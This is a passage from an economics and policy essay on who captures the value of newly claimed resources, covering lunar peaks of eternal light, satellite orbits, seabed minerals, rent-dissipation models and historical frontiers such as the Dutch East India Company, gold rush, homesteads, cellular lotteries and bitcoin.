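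Elsewhere on the Moon, night lasts about 14 Earth days, and equipment needs heavy batteries to survive the cold. A solar panel on one of these peaks can work almost all the time. The peaks also lie near craters that have had no sunlight for billions of years and may contain ice. According to The Business Times' *China hunts for lunar ice in one of solar system's coldest places*, the ice could provide drinking water, oxygen and rocket fuel, and the United States, China, India and Russia all have plans for the south polar region.

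The peaks cover about one of the Moon's 38 million square kilometres. (Elvis and colleagues also describe them as a hundredth of a billionth of the surface, but that would be only about 400 square metres.) The permanently dark craters cover 0.1% of the Moon. At the south pole, surveys have found no place that is always lit. The areas with sunlight more than 70% of the time measure only a few hundred square metres each, so a single country or company could occupy all of them.

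Elvis and colleagues imagine a country laying a bare wire, at least 100 metres long, along one of these narrow strips to serve as a radio telescope. It would observe the Sun without interruption at wavelengths above 10 metres, which the Earth's atmosphere blocks. A small rover could unroll the wire, and the telescope would have a genuine scientific purpose.

Article XII of the treaty requires equipment on the Moon to be open to representatives of other countries, but visitors must give notice and avoid interfering with normal operations. Any machine that came close would disturb the wire's radio signals and might knock over its posts, so the country could refuse all visitors. It would not have claimed sovereignty, and might say explicitly that it owned nothing, but nobody else could put a solar panel there.

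Other countries could ask for consultations under Article IX, but the treaty has no court or procedure to decide the dispute. The occupying country could trade access to the peak for concessions elsewhere. Elvis and colleagues conclude that it would own the peak in every important respect except legal title.

The monopoly in this example is less secure than it looks, for two reasons. First, it depends on other countries agreeing that the ban on interference overrides the right to visit, and a powerful country might land anyway. Second, the shortage of sites depends on equipment. At the south pole, a platform 10 metres above the ground would be in sunlight more than 90% of the time anywhere in an area of about 200 by 500 metres. That area is hundreds of times larger than one of the ground-level sites, so companies that can build tall masts would have more sites to choose from.

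Elvis and colleagues doubt that countries will agree on a new treaty. They suggest licences that expire or need renewal, so nobody can hold a peak forever, perhaps with compensation for countries that are shut out. They also propose judging whether an experiment's effect on the site is proportionate to its scientific aim. The International Court of Justice did something similar in 2014, when it ordered Japan to stop a whaling programme because the killing was not for scientific purposes. But the court had jurisdiction over Japan, and there were still whales left to protect. A ruling about the Moon might come long after the occupier had built a base.

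### Safety zones and the talks at the United Nations

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, use safety zones to keep visitors at a distance. A country announces a zone around its operations and explains what could cause harmful interference there. Other signatories agree to coordinate with that country before entering. The zone should be sized to suit the activity and ends when the activity does. The signatories also promise to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies, and affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation.

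A safety zone is therefore a duty to consult rather than a property line. However, a "temporary" zone could last forty years if the mine it protects runs that long. The zones could also be much larger than the sites they protect. NDTV's *NASA Chief Warns China Could Lock US Out Of Lunar South Pole* reports that safety protocols call for exclusion perimeters of one to five kilometres around landing craft. A circle with a one-kilometre radius covers about three square kilometres, and one with a five-kilometre radius covers about 79. Either area is larger than that of all the peaks of eternal light combined, although the peaks are too scattered for one circle to contain them all.

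In September 2026, NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, warned that China could use such zones to shut the United States out of the best places around Shackleton Crater, near the south pole. China had planned to send its Chang'e-7 mission there but had postponed the launch in August. Isaacman was describing a risk, not a plan China had announced. Still, the first country to land might benefit from a broad reading of the safety rules, which could let it keep others away from the best sites.

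NASA (2026) reported in October that Uzbekistan had become the 77th country to sign the accords. China and Russia have not signed. Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026) points out that the accords are not binding, do not change the treaty and create no body to enforce it.

A working group at the United Nations is trying to write principles that all sides can accept. Freeland and Ahmed (2025), in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, reported that delegates broadly agreed that mining must preserve free access to all areas of the Moon and must not amount to national appropriation. Delegates had no common understanding on whether extraction is itself appropriation or whether countries may declare safety zones, the two questions a mining company most needs answered.

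One proposed definition of "space resources" would also exclude satellite orbits, radio frequencies and solar energy. If the group adopted it, the principles would cover the ice in a crater but not the sunlight that makes a peak of eternal light on its rim valuable.

In April 2026, the group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and to hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. It hopes for consensus in 2027. Under the workplan in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the General Assembly could then adopt the principles. Even if adopted, they would only be recommendations. Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, expect the draft to attract wide support without resolving the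 fundamental disagreements.

China published its own position in October. Xinhua's *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026) calls for equitable access for all countries, with the United Nations as the main place to make rules. It opposes exclusive arrangements and the use of domestic law to put up barriers to other countries' activities in space. The paper does not specify who should own extracted material.

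Unclear rules favour whoever can land first. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that if exclusive seizures of space resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. They also expect star systems to be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the first settler might keep a whole system indefinitely without legal recognition.

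### Orbits and radio frequencies

The race for satellite orbits and radio frequencies is well under way. Satellites that use the same frequencies can interfere with each other's signals, so governments coordinate through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. A company asks its government to file its plans with the ITU, which publishes them. A government that files later generally has to make sure its satellites will not interfere with those in earlier filings.

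The first operator to file gets priority in using the frequencies but does not own them. To keep that priority, it must start using them within seven years. A large constellation in low orbit must then have 10% of its satellites in place within two years of that deadline, half within five years and all within seven. The priority can last as long as the operator keeps replacing its old satellites.

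This is first possession on paper, and physical control follows years later. This encourages ambitious filings, because a filing costs very little compared with a constellation. At the end of December 2025, China filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. To keep full priority for just one, it would need about 9,700 satellites in orbit within nine years, equal to roughly two-thirds of all the satellites working when it filed.

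In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres, orbiting between 500 and 2,000 kilometres above the Earth. A million is about seventy times the number of satellites working at the time, most of which already belonged to SpaceX. The ITU's rules cover radio interference and do not reserve low orbits themselves, but a company that fills a layer of space with satellites makes it more dangerous and expensive for anyone else to use. Equipment already in place can therefore exclude others without legal title, as it can on the lunar peaks.

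Regulators could sell these rights, as they often do with frequencies for ground-based networks. An FCC auction of frequencies for mobile phones raised about $81 billion in 2021. But an American law from 2000 prevents the FCC from auctioning frequencies for international satellite services, so satellite operators pay fees and construction costs but not the market value of the frequencies. Latecomers may have to pay much more. In September 2025, SpaceX agreed to buy frequency licences from EchoStar, a listed company, for about $17 billion.

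EchoStar's public shareholders gained from the sale because their company already held the licences. But investors who bought SpaceX shares in June 2026 paid an offer price that already included whatever buyers thought the orbits might be worth, because SpaceX had announced its plan for a million satellites five months earlier.

### Minerals on the seabed

Common ownership can come under pressure once a resource looks profitable, as it has on the deep ocean floor. Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover large areas of the Pacific seabed. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea makes minerals beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. Companies need a sponsoring member country and a contract from the International Seabed Authority to explore or mine these minerals. The authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, but at the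 start of 2026 it still had no rules for commercial mining.

The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law, and The Metals Company, which held exploration rights through the authority, applied for an American permit within days. In January 2026, the government combined the exploration and mining applications into a single procedure, and the company submitted a new application for about 65,000 square kilometres, a little less than the area of Ireland. Many members of the authority consider mining under an American permit illegal. As with lunar ice, a miner's title could therefore be valid in the United States but disputed elsewhere.

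The Metals Company listed in 2021, long before any government was ready to let it mine. Its share price rose from about $1 at the start of 2025 to more than $6 at the end of the year, as legal recognition became more likely. Because the company was already listed, public shareholders received this gain. They had also taken the risk, and those who bought at $10 in 2021 still had a loss.

### What an investor can buy today

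An investor can buy shares in a company that might claim an unowned resource, but not in the resource itself. The shares also expose the investor to all the company's other businesses and debts. Besides SpaceX and The Metals Company, the choices include Intuitive Machines, an American builder of lunar landers listed on Nasdaq, and its Japanese competitor ispace, listed in Tokyo. Some websites sell certificates for plots on the Moon, but no government recognizes them.

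An index fund can hold all of the listed companies competing for a resource, but not every possible claimant. Suppose ten organizations each have an equal chance of taking a site worth $10 billion, and five of them are listed. Together, the listed companies' chances are worth $5 billion, and the fund's investors own part of that. The investors get nothing if the winner is a government, a private company or a company that does not exist yet.

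Such winners are quite likely on the Moon. Chang'e-7 belongs to the Chinese state. According to NDTV, the large lander that might beat it to the south pole in 2027 belongs to Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded and has funded largely from his own fortune.

Diversified investors might gain little even if the winner is a listed company. If SpaceX obtained orbits or lunar sites worth $1 billion more than anyone had expected, an investor with 0.05% of the company, as in the earlier example, would gain $500,000, compared with $10 million for an investor with 1%.

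## Who keeps the gain when claimants race

A company that claims a lunar site worth $10 billion gains only $1 billion if it had to spend $9 billion to beat its rivals there. Economists call this rent dissipation, the loss of a resource's value to the costs of racing to claim it. Rent dissipation matters to diversified holders because the insider rent rate, ρ, includes only what claimants receive above their costs. If the rivals together spend as much as the site is worth, they are no richer as a group, and the holder's share of total wealth does not fall.

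### Spending to win

Suppose N identical companies compete for a site worth V. Each company's chance of winning equals its fraction of everything the companies spend, as in a lottery where every dollar buys one ticket. The losers get nothing back. If a company spends x and all of them together spend X, its expected gain is

Vx/X − x

The company keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Identical companies each spend X/N, so

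X = (N − 1)V/N

Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, derive this result from economist Gordon Tullock's model. Two companies competing for a $10 billion site spend $2.5 billion each, half the site's value in total. If one of them spent another $100 million, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to just under 51%. That increase is worth about $98 million, less than the extra spending. Ten companies spend $900 million each, 90% of the site's value in total, and each can expect a net gain of only $100 million. They would do much better to spend nothing and draw lots, but then any one of them could win the site by spending a little.

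The companies lose even more if the highest spender always wins. A rival could beat any predictable amount by spending slightly more, so each company has to choose its spending at random. According to Hillman and Long, equal rivals then spend, between them, the full value of the prize on average, even if there are only two. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculate in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that total spending exceeds the prize in half of such contests when there are two rivals, and in 44% when there are very many.

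People in laboratory experiments spend more than Tullock's model predicts. *Behavior in Contests* (Sheremeta 2014) describes a 1989 experiment in which pairs of people competed for $8. The model predicts that each will spend $2, but they spent $2.24 on average. Across 30 experiments, the median excess was 72%, and in several of them participants lost money on average. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, since more than 40% of participants in one experiment spent money to win a prize worth nothing. Overconfidence could add to the waste. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Sekeris 2025) shows that it attracts more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize.

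Outside the laboratory, lobbyists often seem to spend very little compared with the favours they hope to win. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, offer an explanation for both findings. If each extra dollar of prize matters less to the contestants than the one before, they spend too much on small prizes and relatively little on large ones. Extra dollars may matter less to a founder who already has a fortune, but this is less likely for a company whose thousands of shareholders would each receive a small part of the prize. Hillman and Long add that researchers can seldom observe what contestants spend, so nobody knows how much of a large prize a real race uses up.

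### Arriving too early

Rivals can also waste a resource by claiming it too soon. Barzel (1968) made this argument about inventions in *Optimal timing of innovations*, and Haddock applied it to land in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*. Anderson and Hill (1990) also studied such races in *The Race for Property Rights*.

Suppose a resource could yield R a year, and R grows at rate g as demand rises. Claiming the resource has a one-time cost of C, and the owner receives every later yield. If the interest rate r is higher than g, a claim is worth R/(r − g).

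A claimant without rivals should wait until the yield lost by waiting another year, R, equals the interest saved on the cost, rC. Equal rivals won't wait that long. As long as a claim is worth more than it costs, each of them would gain by moving slightly before the others, so one of them claims the resource as soon as its value covers the cost, which happens when R = (r − g)C.

If C is 100, r is 5% and g is 3%, a lone claimant waits until the yield is 5, when the claim is worth 250, and gains 150. Racers claim the resource when the yield is only 2 and the claim is worth 100, exactly what it costs. They are about 30 years early, since the yield takes that long to grow from 2 to 5. The race destroys the whole value of waiting for the best date, which is about 33 at the moment they claim (150, discounted at 5% a year).

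The waste is hard to see because the winner ends up with a working mine. But for three decades, the mine yields less than the 5 a year the owner could have earned by investing 100 elsewhere, and these shortfalls cancel out the later profits.

Haddock gives a similar example with farmers, whose labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. A plot in the West would earn less today, but its yield rises by 10 a year. The best time to move is when the plot yields 200. But at an interest rate of 10%, some farmer will move ten years earlier, when it yields only 100, because otherwise someone else will claim it first. The losses from moving early again cancel the entire gain.

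In these examples, the race leaves the resource itself unharmed. But *Property Law* (Lueck and Miceli, 2004) explains that under the rule of capture, which governs fish and oil, fishing crews catch too many fish too early and neighbouring landowners drill too many wells. If all users have the same costs, more of them keep arriving until none earns more than a normal return.

### A leader with lower costs

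A race uses up the whole gain only if the rivals are equal. Suppose the leader would pay 100 to claim the resource, while the nearest rival, who has an older rocket, would pay 150. The rival will not claim it until the claim is worth 150, which happens when the yield is 3. The leader can wait until just before then, pay 100 and keep 50.

That is still 17 years before the best date. Waiting for the best date would have been worth 64 at that point, so the leader keeps 78% of the most it could have gained. The table shows the result for other rivals.

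| Nearest rival's cost | Yield when the leader claims | Years before the best date | Leader's gain | Fraction of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 30.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 110 | 2.2 | 27.4 | 10 | 26% |
| 150 | 3 | 17.0 | 50 | 78% |
| 200 | 4 | 7.4 | 100 | 97% |
| 250 | 5 | 0 | 150 | 100% |

Even a 10% difference in costs saves about a quarter of the gain. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, used models of this kind to argue that first possession need not be as wasteful as earlier economists had thought. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources* reports that early models of resources anyone may use assumed identical users and predicted that the whole gain would be lost, but later theory and observation showed that some users continue to earn more than their costs.

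Tullock's lottery gives a similar result. If one of two companies could earn $10 billion from a site and the other only $5 billion, they would spend $3.3 billion in total under Hillman and Long's formula. The stronger company can expect to gain $4.4 billion, compared with $2.5 billion against an equal rival.

Bitcoin mining is a real-world example of this kind of contest. The network pays a fixed total reward, roughly in proportion to each miner's computing power. In the model in *Bitcoin* (2018), a miner whose costs are 20% lower than another active miner's must have at least 20% of all the computing power. Moderate cost differences are therefore enough to leave a few miners with most of it. The paper concludes that the concentration of mining at the time was a natural result of Bitcoin's rules, not a temporary condition.

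The leader may do even better if everybody knows who has the lowest costs. Lueck and Miceli cite models of patent races in which weaker rivals who know this never start, so the leader can wait for the best date. But this works only if the leader can see a rival start and still finish first. If a rival could complete its claim before the leader could react, the leader in the example would still have to move by the time the yield reached 3.

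An advantage also disappears if rivals can easily copy it. If the company with the older rocket could buy the leader's design, both would have a cost of 100 and the gain would fall to zero. Lueck and Miceli doubt that copying will remove every difference, because some people are more talented than others and some happen to be in the right place.

### What outsiders miss

Suppose all existing wealth is $100 billion, and a diversified holder has 1% of it but owns no part of the companies that might claim a new $10 billion site. If one company takes the site for nothing, total wealth rises to $110 billion and the holder's share falls to 0.91%. If two equal companies compete in Tullock's lottery and spend $5 billion between them, total wealth rises to $105 billion and the share falls to 0.95%. If ten compete, they spend $9 billion, so total wealth rises to $101 billion and the share falls to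 0.99%.

The holder has $1 billion in all three cases. The holder's share of total wealth is larger when competition is fiercer, but only because the claimants end up poorer. The holder misses little by staying out of a race between ten equal rivals, because outside investors would have earned little more than a normal return. The main loss is whatever else $9 billion worth of rockets, fuel and engineers' time could have produced.

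Racing costs also reduce the expected gain in the earlier example of an index fund that owns five of the ten contenders for such a site. The five companies' chances are worth $5 billion before costs, but in Tullock's lottery the companies spend a total of $4.5 billion, so their shareholders can expect a combined gain of only $500 million.

When one competitor has much lower costs than the rest, an index fund's investors share in the gain only if they already own part of that competitor. If the fund holds all nine of its rivals but not the leader itself, the fund gets nothing.

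Property law that prevents waste can make this problem worse. Lueck and Miceli find that courts and legislators tend to award ownership at the stage when claimants differ most, which discourages weaker rivals from racing. This preserves more of the resource's value, but the strongest claimant receives that value. Unless that claimant has to pay for the claim, the rule also raises ρ.

### Suppliers to the race

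Rivals pay companies that build rockets, sell fuel or employ surveyors. Haddock argues that this spending is mostly a real loss, not a transfer to these suppliers, because it uses up labour and materials that had other uses. If a launch costs $100 million to provide and many companies can offer one, competition keeps the price near $100 million, however valuable the site is. A shop selling shovels in a gold rush likewise makes large profits only until other shops open.

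A supplier can earn much more if nobody else can provide what it sells. In the timing example, suppose the entire cost of 100 is for a launch, and one company owns the only suitable rocket. If it charges 250 and refuses to lower its price, equal rivals will wait until the claim is worth 250, which happens on the best date, when the yield reaches 5. The supplier makes a profit of 150, the claimants earn only a normal return, and the race wastes nothing. A second company with an equally good rocket would force the price back towards 100, and the rivals would again claim the resource 30 years early.

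Diversified investors gain from a race if they own its scarce suppliers, even when every claimant is privately held. SpaceX, for example, could profit by selling launches to rival claimants as well as by making its own claims. Engineers with rare skills could also demand higher pay, and that part of the gain would not reach shareholders.

### Secrecy and force

These calculations assume that everyone knows what the resource is worth. Suppose instead that a company's private survey shows a site will yield twice as much as its rivals believe. The rivals will claim the site when they think it is worth 100, though it is really worth 200. The company can wait to claim it until just before then and keep 100, as it would if its rivals had costs of 200.

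But to do this, the company needs to know what its rivals believe. Haddock points out that a cautious claimant that does not know this may claim the site as soon as its own estimate covers the cost, giving up the entire gain to avoid losing the site. A secret survey is valuable only if the company can also guess how much others have found out.

The models also assume that other people respect the claim. Haddock notes that the Normans knew the Saxons had been in England first and invaded anyway. In his view, first possession is "a civilized form of mightiest possession", because it works only if somebody is strong enough to enforce it. Where no government does so, claimants must pay for guards and weapons as well as rockets. Governments may also compete to control the territory, which creates another wasteful race.

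Taxpayers may pay for this protection. If a government pays half of every claimant's cost of 100, equal rivals will claim the resource when the yield is only 1, another 23 years earlier. The race then wastes the subsidy too. If the government supports only one company, the subsidy works like a cost advantage, and that company's owners can keep a gain that taxpayers partly paid for.

### Winners, losers and shared dangers

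A race can make the winner a fortune even if the average competitor gains almost nothing. If ten companies each spend $900 million competing for a $10 billion site, the winner gains $9.1 billion and the nine losers together lose $8.1 billion. Anyone who looks only at the winner will greatly overestimate ρ.

According to Dickson and colleagues, contestants who dislike risk spend less, which also reduces the waste and leaves more of the prize. When a company's owners keep part of the prize, that gain partly compensates them for the risk of losing everything. Diversified investors bear such risks more easily than a founder with a single company, so listed companies might spend more on a race than private ones.

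Some races endanger people as well as money. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose advances raise the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. In its model, if neither company can quickly see that the other has stopped, both may race until the disaster happens. In the model of AI development in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Owning part of every competitor would not protect an investor against such a disaster.

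### Machines that copy themselves

In the timing model, racers lose the whole gain because they can see the value of a claim slowly approaching its cost. A sudden fall in cost would change the result. Suppose a site is worth 90 but costs 100 to claim, so nobody has claimed it yet. One company then builds a mining robot that can copy itself from local materials, which cuts the company's cost of claiming the site to 1. The company gains 89 immediately. It could then send copies to thousands of similar sites before its rivals had finished their first robot.

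If the rivals had expected this, they would have raced to build the robot and might have spent as much on research as all those sites were worth, as in Barzel's argument about inventions. If the breakthrough surprised them, the existing owners of the company that made it would keep most of the gain.

Cheap copying could also make claimants more equal. If the robot's design leaked, or its maker sold it to everyone, all the rivals would have a cost of 1 and would compete for the remaining sites in other ways, such as with faster rockets. Each site would still be worth 90, so together they could spend up to 89 per site to get there first. Self-copying machines may therefore lead to great waste once many companies have them, although they favour a leader while only one does.

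### Claims made on paper

A claimant who can win a resource by filing a document does not have to start work too early. Suppose a new law lets anyone reserve the resource forever for a fee of 1, and takes effect when the yield is 2. Whoever files first can wait until the yield is 5 before paying 100 to develop it. This right is worth about 33 on the first day, so the filer gains 32. If the law had required physical work instead, equal rivals would have gained nothing.

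Allowing claims on paper therefore avoids much of the waste but gives the value to the first person to file. Rivals might still spend money to file first, and they might start filing decades earlier if the law allowed it. Oliar and Stern (2019) describe a trade-off in timing, since early awards may go to people who cannot make good use of the resource and late awards prolong the race. A filer without a rocket could sell the right to a company that has one, but would then receive much of the gain for very little work.

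Deadlines for starting work, like the one for satellite frequencies, make it less profitable to reserve resources for the distant future, but they can reduce a right's value by forcing its owner to build too soon. If the filer in the example also had to develop the resource within seven years, the yield would be only about 2.5 by then, and the right would be worth about 16 instead of 33.

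## Who profited from earlier frontiers

In the 1980s, the American government gave away mobile-phone licences by lottery to people who filled in a form. Many winners never intended to build a network and sold their licences to companies that did. In 1602, by contrast, anybody in the Dutch Republic could buy a share of the Asian spice trade before most of the ships had sailed. These two cases can be compared with the American railways, the California gold rush, the homesteads of the American West and bitcoin by looking at what people claimed and how, whether outsiders could buy in beforehand, and who kept the gain.

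### Frontiers that already had owners

Of these six resources, only the radio frequencies and the bitcoins had no previous owner. The other four involved inhabited land, which newcomers took from its owners, often by force.

In 1621, the Dutch East India Company conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg and mace. About 15,000 people lived there, and historians estimate the company killed, enslaved or drove out all but about 1,000. In California, the Native population fell from about 150,000 just before the gold rush to about 30,000 in the early 1870s, through disease, hunger, forced labour and killings by settlers and state-funded militias. The railways and homesteaders received land that the federal government had taken from Native nations by war or through treaties, many of which it later broke. An 1887 law split reservations into individual plots and opened the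 "surplus" to settlers, and under it Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

Figures for investors' returns exclude these losses and count the land as free, so part of what looks like new wealth was a transfer from the previous owners.

### Shares in the spice trade

Between 1595 and 1602, Dutch merchants sent 80 ships to Asia in separate expeditions, which usually earned high returns for their private investors. The Dutch government then merged the rival groups into the Dutch East India Company (VOC) and gave it a 21-year monopoly on the trade. According to World History Encyclopedia, Article 10 of its charter allowed the public to buy shares. More than 1,100 people did so, and the company raised 6.4 million guilders.

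The VOC was fighting Spain and Portugal as well as trading, and by 1609 its war costs exceeded 400,000 guilders a year (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012, *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*). Its first subscribers received no dividend until 1610. Over the next two years, the directors announced dividends worth 162.5% of the original investment, but they lacked the cash and offered mace and nutmeg instead. Many shareholders refused. Spices were hard to sell because the VOC had already flooded the market, according to Westfries Archief's *The world's oldest share*.

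Shareholders who held out for cash received 57.5% of their investment in 1612, 42.5% in 1613 and 62.5% in 1616. They had paid for their shares in instalments between 1603 and 1606, so their return was about 5% a year. The company's Amsterdam branch was borrowing at up to 7%, so its lenders may have done better over this period, although the shareholders still owned their shares.

Shareholders in the Dutch East India Company had little say in how it used their money. The charter promised to wind up the business in 1612 and return the capital, but the government let the directors ignore this. Isaac Lemaire, a former director, had protested in 1609 that doing so would be illegal and unfair. From 1612 on, a shareholder who wanted to leave had to find a buyer.

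The investment paid off in the long run. Global Financial Data's *The First and the Greatest* puts the average dividend over the company's life at about 18% of the original capital a year, and by the end of the seventeenth century a share was worth five times its nominal value, according to Hart Amsterdam's *The birth of the stock market*. Most of this gain went to outsiders who had bought early. At the end of 1612, the directors owned only about 14% of the Amsterdam branch's shares. Later buyers earned much less, because the share price was around four times the nominal value for most of the company's existence. At that price, an 18% dividend gave them about 4.5% a year. Dividends stopped after 1782, and the Dutch state dissolved the indebted company in 1799.

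### Railways and their land

American railways needed even more money. Between 1850 and 1871, Congress granted them about 130 million acres, nearly the area of France. Under an 1862 law, the companies that built the first line to the Pacific received ten square miles of land for every mile of track, which rose to twenty in 1864. They also received government loans of $16,000 to $48,000 a mile. A company received the land only as it completed the track, so it first raised money by selling bonds and shares in New York and Europe.

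Anyone with savings could own part of the railway frontier by buying shares. By 1900, railways made up about 63% of the value of the American stock market, so someone who invested in every listed company in proportion to its market value would have had most of that money in railways.

Railway insiders often profited before ordinary investors did. The men who controlled the Union Pacific hired their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, to build the line at inflated prices. Estimates of their profit range from about $13 million to $23 million. The Northern Pacific had the largest land grant, about 40 million acres, and its bankers advertised its bonds to small savers across the country. The bankers' firm failed in 1873, and the railway went bankrupt two years later. In the depression of the 1890s, companies that owned about a quarter of the country's track were bankrupt at the same time.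 Much of the benefit of the new lines went to farmers and merchants, who paid less to move their goods and whose land rose in value.

### Gold for anyone with a shovel

A gold miner in 1848 needed a pan, a shovel and enough food to last until the first find. Most miners paid for the journey from savings or family loans. A saver in Boston could not invest in the Californian gold rush as a whole.

The gold lay on land that the United States had just taken from Mexico. Federal policy gave all the rents from minerals on this land to private parties, according to *Gold Rush Legacy* (Clay and Wright, 2024). The miners in each district wrote their own rules, which protected people who were actively working their claims. But Clay and Wright find that the rules often favoured whoever would start digging sooner, so claim jumping, or taking over ground that somebody else had claimed, became the most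 common way to get a claim.

Miners in the California gold rush generally gained little or even nothing, while people in other occupations tended to do better. *Migrating to Riches* (Clay and Jones, 2008) bases these findings on the censuses of 1850 and 1852. The Oakland Museum of California reports that the average find fell from $20 a day to $8 by 1851, when a single egg could cost 50 cents and an onion a dollar. As in the models of races between equal rivals, new miners kept arriving until there was little left to gain.

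When the easy gold ran out, mining became expensive and outsiders could invest. Silver mines on Nevada's Comstock Lode, which was discovered in 1859, needed deep shafts and pumps. Their owners sold shares to the public in San Francisco, which opened a stock exchange in 1862. Most of these mining companies charged their shareholders more than they paid them in dividends. The best-known exception was Consolidated Virginia. Four partners quietly bought control of it for roughly $100,000, shortly before their miners struck an enormous body of ore in 1873.

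### Homesteads and land runs

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered 160 acres of public land for a small fee to any adult citizen who lived on it and farmed it for five years. Immigrants who intended to become citizens could also apply. Each person could claim one homestead, and companies could not claim any. Settlers eventually obtained about 270 million acres through 1.6 million successful claims, but a large minority of those who filed gave up before they received title.

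A farm still needed a house, tools and animals, which cost at least several hundred dollars. Outsiders could help pay for these by lending, and in the 1880s savers in the eastern states bought large numbers of western farm mortgages. The savers earned interest, but the rise in the value of the land went to the farmer. Shareholders in some timber and cattle companies did gain from land claims, but only because the companies fraudulently paid people to file claims and hand over the land afterwards.

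Settlers in the Oklahoma land runs raced each other to claim land under the same rule. At noon on 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people set off across nearly two million acres, enough for only about 12,000 homesteads. Some of the others got plots in the new towns, and many went home with nothing. In 1866 the government had forced the Creek and Seminole nations to give up the land for 30 and 15 cents an acre respectively. It paid them about $4.2 million more in 1889 so that settlers could have it.

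People who sneaked in before the Oklahoma land run started took many of the best plots. In 1901, the government opened another part of Oklahoma by lottery, and about 165,000 people registered for 13,000 homesteads. The lottery removed the advantage of a fast horse, but the whole gain from the land still went to individuals who had paid almost nothing to enter.

### Mobile-phone licences by lottery

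Eighty years later, the FCC had to choose who would run mobile-phone networks in 734 local markets. It created two licences in each. According to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*, the FCC reserved one for a local telephone company and offered the other to everyone else. In the 30 largest markets, officials compared detailed applications, some of which filled several thick binders. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) reports that the FCC then assigned the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989.

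Entering the FCC's lotteries was cheap. The FCC charged nothing until 1987 and later $230, according to Kwerel and Williams in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*. Firms known as application mills produced the required engineering and financial documents in bulk. According to Gattuso (1989), in *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum*, the FCC received fewer than 1,200 applications for the 90 largest markets before it announced the lotteries. After the announcement, it received more than 5,000 for the next 30 markets, almost 93,000 for the 185 after that, and more than 288,000 for the rural markets, the least valuable.

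Hazlett estimates that applicants spent between $500 million and $1 billion, or about $1,250 to $2,500 per application. This was wasteful, but it was less than the licences were worth. The 428 rural markets attracted about 670 applications each. Gattuso cites an investment bank's 1988 estimate that a rural licence was worth about $20 per potential customer. At that rate, the licence for a market of 100,000 people would be worth $2 million, and each application's chance of winning it would be worth about $3,000. The FCC allowed only one entry per person in each market, which probably kept applicants from spending more.

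The winners of cellular licences included a plumber, an accountant and a welder. McCaw Cellular, which was putting together a national network, employed people to travel around the country and buy licences from them. According to RCR Wireless, one winner expected $100,000 for his licence and learned that McCaw would pay seven times as much. Some applicants had shared the risk by forming groups, sometimes of hundreds of people, and agreeing that whoever won would keep a majority of the licence and give the other members small stakes. This let them trade parts of a gain before anyone knew who would receive it, which investors cannot do with future founders who are still children.

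Owners of listed shares did better from cellular licences than from the gold rush. The large telephone companies were listed, and they received many of the reserved licences without buying them from lottery winners, which benefited their shareholders. McCaw listed in 1987, the year American subscribers reached one million, and AT&T bought it in 1994 for about $11.5 billion. By then the industry had grown far faster than almost anyone had predicted, and public shareholders had shared in that growth.

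### Licences by auction

Congress let the FCC sell spectrum licences in 1993. The first auction, in July 1994, brought in $617 million for ten national licences for services such as paging. By February 2001, the FCC had held 33 auctions and raised more than $40 billion, according to *Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton, 2001).

The auctions moved most of the gain from lucky applicants to taxpayers, but some bidders offered too much. In an auction that ended in May 1996, small businesses and their backers bid more than $9 billion on generous credit terms, and some winners declared bankruptcy when they could not pay. In Europe, early auctions of licences for a new generation of mobile networks raised nearly $100 billion, and several listed companies later admitted that their licences were worth far less than they had paid. Their shareholders lost money, although those who were also taxpayers in these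 countries got some of it back.

### Bitcoin and its early miners

Bitcoin is a digital currency issued by software rather than by a government or company. The software gives new coins to miners, people whose computers compete to add the next batch of payments to a public record. When the network started in January 2009, the reward was 50 coins about every ten minutes, and a home computer was powerful enough to win it.

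By November 2012, miners had obtained 10.5 million bitcoins, half of all that will ever exist. At about $12 each, they were worth around $126 million. By January 2024, when the first American exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin directly began trading, miners had issued about 93% of the final supply. A coin then cost about $46,000, so the coins mined by November 2012 would have been worth more than $480 billion, although their owners have permanently lost access to many of them.

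Unlike shares in private companies, bitcoin was easier for amateurs to own than for institutions. An amateur could mine it from the start and buy it on websites from 2010, while most pension funds and index funds could not or would not hold it. Funds that track the S&P 500 gained slight indirect exposure in early 2021, when Tesla, which had just joined the index, bought $1.5 billion worth. Investors who held only index funds therefore missed nearly all of the rise, but could have avoided this by buying a few dollars' worth early on.

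Mining has since become an industry that needs warehouses of specialized machines and cheap electricity. Several mining companies have listed their shares, but their investors own part of a business with high costs and have no claim on the coins that hobbyists mined earlier almost for free.

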